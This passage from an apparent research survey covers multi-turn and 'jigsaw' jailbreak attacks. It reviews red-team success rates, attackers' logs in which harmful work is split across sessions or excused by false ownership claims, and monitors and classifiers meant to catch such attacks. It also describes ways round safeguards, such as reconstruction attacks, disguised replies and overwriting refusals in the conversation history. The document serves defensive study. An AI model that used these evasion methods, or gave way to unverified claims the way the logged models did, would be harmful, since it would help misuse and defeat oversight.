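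The published methods overlap. Zhou and colleagues describe their sub-questions as slightly harmful and leave the most harmful step for the end, so their attack escalates to some extent. Weng and colleagues describe decomposition attacks in general as "progressively leading" the model towards unsafe replies, which would make them a kind of escalation. Srivastav and Zhang distinguish their method from the jigsaw attack because theirs gives different roles to different programs, although both begin by dividing a question.

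The names of attacks don't reliably distinguish the two methods either. *Structured Multi-step Jailbreaking under a Hamiltonian Generative Formulation*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, compares its method to a jigsaw puzzle, but its pieces are complete sub-questions, joined by a story that makes the conversation sound natural. Weng and colleagues' attack shares its name with a different one, described a year earlier in *Foot In The Door* (2024). The earlier attack follows a harmless request with a more sensitive one, and relies on self-perception theory, the idea that people form attitudes by looking at their own behaviour.

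The distinction still matters when a developer decides what to test. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-oss-20B resisted the modified jigsaw attack far better than it resisted Crescendo, so a developer who had run only the jigsaw attack would have thought the model much safer than it was. A claim that a model resists "multi-turn" or "decomposition" attacks means little unless the reader knows whether the test messages were fragments, sub-questions or escalating requests.

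## Red-team surveys of current models and records of misuse

Cisco, a network-equipment company that also sells AI security products, has published two surveys that test many models with the same set of multi-turn attacks. They cover newer models than Yang and colleagues did, and one of their five attack strategies is called "information decomposition and reassembly". Neither survey explains the strategy, but VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks* describes it as breaking a harmful request into innocuous components across turns and then reassembling them. A component could be half a word or a whole sub-question, so the strategy is broader than a jigsaw attack.

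Cisco also runs a public leaderboard of model security, which lists "Jigsaw Puzzle" separately, among its templates for single prompts. This suggests that Cisco's jigsaw test puts all the fragments in one message, and that the decomposition strategy mostly uses other techniques. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Crescendo appears both as a template and as a multi-turn strategy.

### Eight open-weight models

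The first survey, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts, with no follow-up. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo play the attacker in longer conversations, typically of 5 to 10 turns. It pursued 96 harmful goals, using all five strategies for each and adapting its messages to the target's replies. It also judged whether each attack had achieved its goal.

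The table gives success rates in percent. The averages for the two strategies are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Single prompts | All multi-turn attacks | Decomposition and reassembly | Escalation (Crescendo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 | 95.00 | 92.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 | 91.33 | 85.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70 | 86.18 | 86.69 | 89.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07 | 79.65 | 79.66 | 80.19 |
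| Phi-4 | 6.35 | 54.20 | 55.63 | 49.21 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42 | 48.36 | 47.59 | 50.32 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 6.35 | 39.66 | 41.58 | 38.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 | 25.51 | 23.90 |
| Average | 13.11 | 64.21 | 65.37 | 63.65 |

Decomposition did better than escalation on five of the eight models, but by less than two points on average. The largest gaps, about six points on Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, could easily be chance, because each rate probably comes from only about 100 conversations. The survey gives a total of 499 conversations "across all models", but that would be about 12 for each model and strategy, and no number of successes out of 12 comes to 95%. The 499 is more likely the number per model, since 96 goals and five strategies make 480 combinations.

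All five strategies averaged between 62% and 66%, while the rate for decomposition ranged from 26% on Gemma to 95% on Mistral. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. The strategies may also have been less distinct in practice than in name, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, may have written fairly similar conversations whichever strategy it followed.

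The results for GPT-oss-20B are another reason to doubt that Cisco's decomposition attacks split requests into fragments. In Feng and colleagues' test, the model resisted the modified jigsaw attack far better than it resisted Crescendo, but in Cisco's survey decomposition worked slightly better than Crescendo. Cisco's attacker may have mostly asked complete sub-questions, which would explain the difference, but the two tests also used different goals and judges, so this is only weak evidence.

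Chang and colleagues attribute the low success rate of multi-turn attacks on Gemma to Google's emphasis on safety. This is doubtful, since single-prompt attacks succeeded against Gemma more than twice as often as against Phi-4 or GPT-oss-20B. Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the survey, with one billion parameters, and may have failed to follow the conversation.

According to the survey's summary, multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts, but the survey's figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

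### Fifteen closed models

The second survey, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), covers 15 models that customers can use only through the developer's service or a partner's. It used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. That is nearly five attacks per conversation, probably because a "conversation" here means one harmful goal tried with each of the five strategies in turn.

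Multi-turn success ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. This table gives the models for which the survey's text allows a comparison with single prompts, again in percent:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
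| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%.

Across all the models, escalation had the lowest success rate of the five strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play the highest, at 29.89%. Decomposition fell between them, less than ten points above escalation. With about 1,400 attacks per strategy, the gap between the highest and the lowest is probably not due to chance. But it may be weak evidence about the strategies in general, because role-play had the lowest average success rate on the open-weight models.

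Models also varied widely around the averages. For every strategy, including decomposition, the gap between the most and least exposed models was at least 79 points. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did badly against all five strategies.

Turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning led to more refusals, though Cisco's attacks were more varied, so the drop may have other causes too. A developer who tests a model only with reasoning on, or only with it off, could badly misjudge the other configuration.

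### Why the Nova models seemed safer in conversation

Multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single prompts against Amazon's three Nova models. The multi-turn attacks must have been weaker, at least against these models, because an attacker who can send ten messages can also send just one, and so can always do at least as well as an attacker limited to a single prompt. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that conversation makes the models safer.

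Conley and Chang chose their single prompts partly because similar prompts had worked well before. Nova Micro and Nova Lite failed on almost two thirds of them. Presumably some of the prompts exploited a weakness in these models that the multi-turn attacker rarely targeted. A patient attacker would try both single prompts and multi-turn attacks, so Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate of 7.89%, the lowest in the survey, doesn't make it the safest of the 15 models.

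The same objection applies to the models whose rates rose. The single prompts and the conversations differed in wording and probably in the mix of subjects, whereas Gibbs and colleagues compared the same requests in two formats. Also, only the multi-turn attacker could react to a refusal. The surveys show how often two different sets of attacks succeeded, but not how much of the difference came from spreading a request over several turns.

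*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested how much an attacker gains just from reacting to the target's replies. In its benchmark of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another over several rounds, but the defending model treats every message as the start of a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time with the first message alone and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with more rounds.

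The defending model never received the earlier turns, so they couldn't have weakened its refusals, and it couldn't have combined fragments of a request across them. The attacker either learned from the replies or benefited from more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, so repetition could explain much of the result.

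Cisco's multi-turn rates must include some of the same effect. The original jigsaw attack hardly relies on that effect, since the attacker can write every message in advance. This is another reason not to treat GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% as a measure of its vulnerability to split requests.

### The vendor's interest and the developers' figures

Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. Chang and colleagues recommend that companies buy the kind of protection Cisco sells, and Cisco's summary of the second survey links the findings to its product, AI Defense. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and a security company has good reasons to study attacks. But the single prompts in the first survey came from a proprietary database, and Chang and colleagues warn that the judge makes mistakes and that repeating the tests may give different results. Independent replication would be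 more useful than a third survey from Cisco.

The models in the second survey also ran without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is surely right, but the survey doesn't measure how much they reduce it. A product with a good output filter might make harmful answers much harder to get than these rates suggest.

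Developers publish their own test results in model cards or system cards, documents that accompany a new model. For GPT-oss-20B, Chang and colleagues cite OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation, which found refusal rates between 96.0% and 98.2%, and consider it roughly consistent with their own results. It is fairly close to their single-prompt result, in which the model resisted about 94% of attacks, but the model resisted only about 60% of their multi-turn attacks. A reader who took the model card's figure as a general measure of resistance to jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to multi-turn attacks.

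Conley and Chang want developers to publish a success rate for each multi-turn strategy whenever they release a model. This would be an improvement, but readers would learn little about jigsaw attacks unless developers also tested fragments and sub-questions separately, which would take little extra work.

The surveyed models are also no longer the newest. Cisco has since added Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and others to its leaderboard, which it says shows how well each multi-turn strategy works on a given model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four newer models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. The difference between developers evidently persists, though this test covered high-risk misuse in general, not split requests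 specifically.

### Agents given a task in steps

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to browse the web or send emails. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, studied whether agents will carry out a harmful task if the user asks for it one step at a time. Their paper, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), describes STING, a program that plans the steps, invents a harmless-looking identity for the user, and leads the agent through the plan. STING adapts its follow-up messages to the agent's replies, while other models track how many stages the agent has completed.

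On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, STING got agents to complete substantially more of the work than single prompts did. It also did better than multi-turn chatbot attacks adapted to agents. Those attacks also use several turns, so the number of turns can't fully explain STING's results. The plan, the invented identity and the tracking of progress may each have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

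Digital Trends reports that there were 176 scenarios and that models were, in some cases, twice as likely to complete a harmful task when it was given in steps. The doubling is the upper end of the results, not the typical effect. The attack worked about as well in six other languages as in English, although earlier work on chatbots had suggested that safeguards are weaker in languages with less training data. But success rose sharply when the attacker switched languages partway through a task, according to Digital Trends.

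A step of a task differs from a piece of a question because the assistant can act on the step without knowing what comes next. Suppose the restaurant's assistant can also manage files and send emails. A customer might ask it to copy the kitchen handbook, then to delete every page of the copy except those on sauces, and then to email him the result. Each message is a complete instruction, whereas a fragment such as "sau" gives the assistant nothing to do.

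In a jigsaw attack, refusing the final answer prevents nearly all the harm, but an agent that refuses at the last step has already carried out the earlier ones. If the customer has access to the folder with the copied pages, he doesn't need the email.

Steps also leave results in files, accounts or other systems, and a later step can use these results even if the agent no longer has the earlier conversation. Unlike a jigsaw attack, a task in steps can therefore continue in a new session or with a different agent.

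A monitor can check an agent's actions as well as its text, which makes some misuse easier to detect. Emailing an internal document to a stranger, for example, is suspicious whatever the conversation looked like. But many harmful tasks consist entirely of actions that honest users also take, such as looking up a person's address or drafting a message. To detect those tasks, the monitor has to infer the purpose of the whole sequence, as it does when a harmful request is split into sub-questions.

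### What attackers' own logs show

Surveys and experiments measure what a model will do for a tester, but they don't show what criminals try. Some direct evidence of that comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos. Talos collected prompt logs and other files from the computers of people using AI for malicious purposes, mostly to write software or find security flaws. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers had exposed the material online by accident.

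Talos found that some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files, building the components of a malicious program separately so that no part looked bad enough for the model to refuse. Talos calls this an effective way around the safeguards but gives no success rate.

This is task splitting, not a jigsaw attack as defined here. Each request asked for a working component, and the attacker assembled them outside the conversation. It would fall under session splitting in Li and colleagues' taxonomy. A monitor that read one entire session might still miss the purpose.

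Press coverage made splitting sound more dominant than Talos did. Mascellino (2026) put it in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, whereas Talos lists it as one of several methods and names ownership claims among the most common. Many attackers said that they owned the target system, or that the work was part of a security competition or bug bounty programme, and the model often did not require proof.

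Mascellino's clearest example of splitting is a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, so that no agent had the full objective. Talos adds that the operators phrased the tasks with neutral verbs to avoid refusals. This resembles Srivastav and Zhang's method, except that two of the three programs in their method received the whole question.

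Two other cases show why seeing the whole conversation isn't always enough. In one, a man with little programming knowledge used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as his purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool. In the other, a model described a bulk-mail operation as close to phishing, then dropped its objection after the user claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own former customers.

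These logs can't show how common any method is, because they come only from attackers careless enough to leave them exposed. Those attackers may be less skilled than the rest, though Talos also found capable operators in the collection. Attackers who know how to conceal their activity probably also know more ways to get around a refusal.

Talos reports no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks, which suggests that jigsaw attacks were at least rare in the logs it studied. Attackers had little reason to cut words in half when a false claim of ownership would be enough. The type of tool also affects what appears in the logs. Building a program takes many working parts over a long period, so people naturally split the task, while someone who wants the answer to a single forbidden question would more likely use an ordinary chatbot, perhaps in a browser, and leave no log of this kind.

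## Tests of defences that read more than one message

The easiest defence to add against a jigsaw attack is a warning in the system prompt. Yang and colleagues tested one on GPT-4, telling the model that it still knows right from wrong when a question arrives in pieces. They used the 50 AdvBench questions from their comparison with other attacks and allowed fifteen attempts at each. With the warning, the number of questions on which the attack succeeded fell from 46 (92%) to 38 (76%).

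They also tried a warning that other researchers had written to make models harder to persuade. The table gives success per question in percent.

| Attack | No warning | Warning about persuasion | Warning about split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw attack | 92 | 84 | 76 |
| Persuasion | 88 | 38 | Not tested |
| A second model rewrites the prompt | 54 | 14 | Not tested |

The warning about persuasion lowered the success rates of the other two attacks by 50 and 40 points, but lowered the jigsaw attack's by only 8. Even against a model given the warning written for it, the jigsaw attack succeeded more often than the rewriting attack did against a model given no warning.

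Allowing as many as fifteen attempts per question hides any effect that an attacker can overcome by retrying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fall from 92% to 76% per question would mean a fall from about 15.5% to 9% per attempt, so the warning would have stopped about two in five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But the chances differ between questions, and Yang and colleagues report only success per question for this test.

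GPT-4 was also an unlucky choice of model, because splitting the question had barely increased the attack's success on it. The same warning might have helped more on GPT-4o. The researchers didn't check whether the warning made the model more likely to refuse people who paste a long text in parts.

A model's own refusal can also be edited out of the conversation history. When Yang and colleagues overwrote GPT-4o's early refusals and continued the conversation, the attack's success rate per attempt rose from 66.81% to 86.28%. Developers who use a model through its programming interface often supply the history themselves, so they can make such edits. A safeguard outside the model can keep its own record of the conversation.

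### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic runs such safeguards mainly against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and further testing found two ways around them.

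Anthropic calls one way past these classifiers a reconstruction attack. The attacker scatters the pieces of a request through a longer, innocent text, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. The input classifier receives every piece, but the text around them looks harmless. The other way is to have the model disguise its reply, so that it appears to the output classifier to be about something harmless, such as flowers. An attacker can combine the two, and each classifier then has only part of the evidence because it sees only one side of the exchange.

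In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. They found that reconstruction attacks often become detectable once the model starts to reply, because it tends to reassemble the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. They made the new classifier without special training, by letting the existing input classifier keep reading while the model wrote.

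A larger classifier that read both sides of the conversation used 50% more compute than the old design, so Cunningham and colleagues next put two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one screens everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, which makes the decision. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because they only use some extra computing time.

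The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed:

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the model's internal activations at token t, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

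They trained the probe on whole exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. With such labels, ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. They therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to places where the average pointed most strongly to harm. A probe trained this way can let an innocent opening pass and still react later. This suits split questions, because the probe should react to the completed question and not to a fragment such as "sau".

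When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

To test each design, Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

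| Design | Compute, old design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Production queries refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

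The exchange classifier let through fewer than half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the old design, and the final system let through about a quarter as many. But these rates are based on very few jailbreaks. If neither system were better than the old design, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 25% of the time for the exchange classifier and about 15% for the final system. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the last two were tested on a partly new set of questions.

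The time attackers needed gives some further support. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the old design, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. None did so against the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. But experts working outside the bounty programme did find such jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

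The final system's savings in compute are much clearer than its gain in robustness. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. Anthropic also presents the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop can't come from the new architecture, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

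It is uncertain how far these results apply to jigsaw attacks. Cunningham and colleagues' example of a reconstruction attack has all the pieces in one message, and the results don't distinguish between pieces in one message and pieces spread over turns. The exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, so it should receive the fragments either way, provided the surrounding software delivers the conversation correctly. They warn that bugs in such software sometimes created effective jailbreaks by themselves.

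### Monitors that follow a conversation

A probe needs access to the model's internals, and Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects. Several research groups have built session-level monitors for harmful requests in general.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on 98,626 conversations. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set explicit rules about what may follow what in a conversation. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model to keep a running risk score. *TRACE*, whose formal argument appears earlier, trained a chat model to assess the conversation before each reply.

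| Monitor | What it reads | When it acts | Test | Result on attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | The last 24 messages, replies included | Estimated probability of a jailbreak is at least 50% | 14,038 conversations, 41.7% of them jailbreaks | Caught 92.1% | 2.8% of harmless conversations |
| Li and colleagues' SpecGuard | All messages and replies | One turn, or two in a row, match one of ten rules | 10,075 conversations in three sets | Caught 98.4%, 96.9% and 90.7% | 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6% of conversations labelled negative |
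| Ma and colleagues' THRD | New message, history and earlier replies | Risk score passes 3.5 | Two multi-turn attacks on two small models | 0.2% to 4.0% succeeded | 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless single prompts |
| *TRACE* | The conversation up to the new message | Its own risk score reaches 4 out of 5 | Seven multi-turn attacks, 120 harmful goals | 14.5% succeeded | About 7% of harmless single prompts not fully answered |

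The rows aren't comparable, because the first two monitors label finished conversations while the other two were tested against an attacker who reacts. The false alarms also come from different material, since THRD and TRACE were tested on single prompts written to sound dangerous. The undefended models already refused many of these prompts, 9.6% and 16.0% in THRD's case.

None of these tests focuses on fragmented requests. The attacks mostly use escalation, personas or complete questions, so each monitor's performance against jigsaw attacks has to be inferred from how it works.

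Hu and colleagues' detector has two levels. The first cuts each message off at 256 tokens and summarises it separately as a list of 768 numbers. The second processes these summaries in order, with labels for who wrote each message, and can also use individual words from the messages. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second level with a simple average of the summaries, the share of attacks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. This fits the earlier argument that averaging loses information about how messages relate, even though each summary contains far more information than a single risk score.

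Some of the test material comes close to a jigsaw attack, including the coded prompts of Gibbs and colleagues and FRACTURED-SORRY-Bench, which Hu and colleagues describe as multi-step attacks with benign turns in between. But the overall figures combine these with the rest of the test material. The first level would summarise "sau" and "ce" separately, and it isn't obvious that the second level could recognise the word they form. The set-up instruction should be easier to spot if it is still there, but the 24-message limit removes the beginning of any conversation longer than about twelve exchanges.

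SpecGuard makes its reasoning explicit. A set of text matchers first records simple facts about each turn, for instance that the user states a harmful aim or that the reply gives a procedure. The rules then combine these facts. One of them reads, in slightly simplified form:

F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantial help))

F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". The rule matches if a customer says he wants to copy the secret sauce, then writes "go on", and the assistant gives him quantities. A rule matches only if the assistant gives a helpful reply, so a suspicious question can't set off an alarm by itself. SpecGuard can hold the reply back until it has checked the rules, which suits jigsaw attacks because all the harm comes in one reply.

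The first half of the rule is the difficulty, because in a jigsaw attack no message states a harmful aim and the matchers have only "sau" to match. The six rules that link two turns added only 381 detections, about 7% of all the attacks that SpecGuard caught. On their own, the four rules for single turns caught far more than any of the four guard models that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, though some of the facts in those rules summarise earlier turns.

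THRD gives the new message a risk score R from 1 to 5, then adds something for the past:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βr²)

The term h is positive if the history up to the previous turn looked malicious, and r is positive if the previous reply might have helped with something harmful. The constants α and β set their weights. If scores keep rising, THRD adds a penalty. The model answers cautiously when the score is above 2.0 and refuses when it is above 3.5.

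The factor in front of the root gives the history the most weight when the new message looks harmless. For the one-word signal in a jigsaw attack, R would be 1 and the history would count in full, which is what a defender wants. The check on replies is less suitable, because it runs after the user has received the reply and affects only the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely does all the damage, which is reasonable for gradual escalation but not for a jigsaw attack, where the first helpful reply contains the whole harmful answer.

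Once THRD refuses a request, it refuses every later one in the session. Without this rule, the success rate of one attack on Llama 3 8B rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. The rule would also counter attacks that overwrite a refusal, as long as the operator stores the decision where the user can't edit it. But a single false alarm blocks an honest user for the rest of the session, and tests with single prompts can't measure how often that would happen.

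The monitors differ widely in speed. THRD took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, a delay few people would tolerate in a chat. SpecGuard took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor.

### Why most alarms would be false

Hu and colleagues report that 95.9% of the conversations their detector flagged were jailbreaks. As with Corll's filter, this figure, the precision, would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. The test contained 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations, and the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks. The share of harmless conversations that it flagged follows from these numbers:

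0.921 × (5,856 / 8,182) × (0.041 / 0.959) ≈ 0.028

The detector flags 2.8% of harmless conversations, as the table shows. If one conversation in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million conversations would contain 100 jailbreaks. The detector would catch about 92 of them, but it would also flag about 28,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 305 would be correct.

This calculation requires knowing the share of attacks in the test. If half of the test conversations had been attacks, the same precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, and about one flag in 430 would be correct.

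The detector could flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000, roughly 300 times fewer than it did, if half its flags were to be correct at this rate of attack. Its false-alarm rate in ordinary use might well be below 2.8%, because Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that resemble attacks. But they judged each conversation only once, whereas a live monitor would judge it again after every message, with another chance of a false alarm each time.

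The action taken on a flag matters as much as how often flags are correct. Blocking 28,000 harmless conversations to stop 92 attacks would be unreasonable if the attacks concerned only a restaurant's sauce. Sending those 28,000 conversations to a second, slower check may be quite practical. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about one in ten of the remaining flags would be correct.

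Two checks rarely make independent mistakes, since a harmless conversation that one wrongly flags will often be flagged by the other too. This is a reason to combine different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together performed best.

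The final system refused 0.05% of production queries, or five in 10,000. If one query in 10,000 were an attack, at most one refusal in five would be correct. This is far better than one in 305, but the system is designed to detect a much narrower kind of harm, and nobody outside the company knows how common real attacks are.

### Writing out the joined request

Models refuse explicit requests more reliably than implied ones, so a guard might do better if it wrote out what the user is asking for before judging it. In a jigsaw attack, the attacker tells the target model not to write out the joined question, but a separate guard doesn't have to follow that instruction.

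The evidence for this idea is indirect. GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers when it could write out the question, and the models in Fu and colleagues' experiment could rebuild split goals.

TRACE comes closest to putting the idea into practice. Before each reply, the model lists which of eleven signs of manipulation it sees, such as splitting a task or hiding intent in code. It then writes the most plausible innocent and harmful readings of the conversation and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these scores to set a risk score from 1 to 5. The model answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

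After this training, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, down from 74.9%. Two types of attack not used in the training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The model fully answered about 93% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the same as before. With the best competing defence, 31.4% of attacks succeeded and the model fully answered only 53% of the harmless prompts.

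These results can't show that writing out the harmful reading made the difference, because the training also taught the model when to refuse. TRACE also has the model write out the user's likely intention, which isn't the same as the literal question that a set of fragments spells out. It adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 under attack.

The innocent reading is probably important, because a guard that looks only for a hidden request may well find one in any odd collection of messages. A customer who sends "sau", then "sorry, phone", then "ce without nuts?" is asking about an allergy. TRACE requires both readings, which gives the model a reason to let these messages through.

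A guard can also join the pieces into the wrong question, as GPT-4o-mini did, and let the request through because that question is harmless. A short program that joined the messages in order would avoid this error, but it would fail if the set-up instruction specified another order or a code.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give one guard the same split requests with and without the step of writing out the question. The requests would include both forbidden and harmless questions. Without the harmless ones, a guard that flagged every split request would get a perfect score.

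### Requests spread over several sessions

A session-level monitor cannot join pieces that are in different sessions. Transient Turn Injection, an attack described in April 2026, exploits this by spreading an attempt over separate sessions. The criminals in Cisco Talos's logs did something similar when they built programs in parts.

A jigsaw attack can rarely use this gap, because the target model must receive every fragment. But the guard must also receive everything the target does, including notes the assistant keeps between sessions and files it opens. Sub-questions are harder to catch because no single model or guard has to receive them all.

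An operator has to link sessions to detect attacks split across them. Linking by account is easy, but an attacker can open several accounts or use several companies' assistants. The operator would then have to match accounts by payment details, network addresses or writing style, and companies would have to share what they found.

Linking sessions also reduces privacy for users who aren't attackers. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and some start a new conversation to keep one subject separate from another. An operator that links their sessions has to store conversations for longer and tie them to a person, which makes the records more valuable to thieves, courts and curious employees.

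False alarms also accumulate when an operator judges people instead of conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags 2.8% of harmless conversations, each independently, a customer who has 200 of them in a year has about a 99.7% chance of getting at least one flag. The operator would have to look for patterns across many flags, but people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as nurses or security researchers, would probably show such patterns too.

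An operator could protect privacy by deleting the text and keeping only a risk score for each session. But this has the same problem as scoring messages one at a time. The customer who asks on Monday which vegetables the kitchen buys, and on Thursday whether any dish contains anchovies, would leave two low scores, just as a customer planning his dinner would. Short summaries of each session would preserve more of the information a monitor needs, but also more that the customer may have wanted to keep private.
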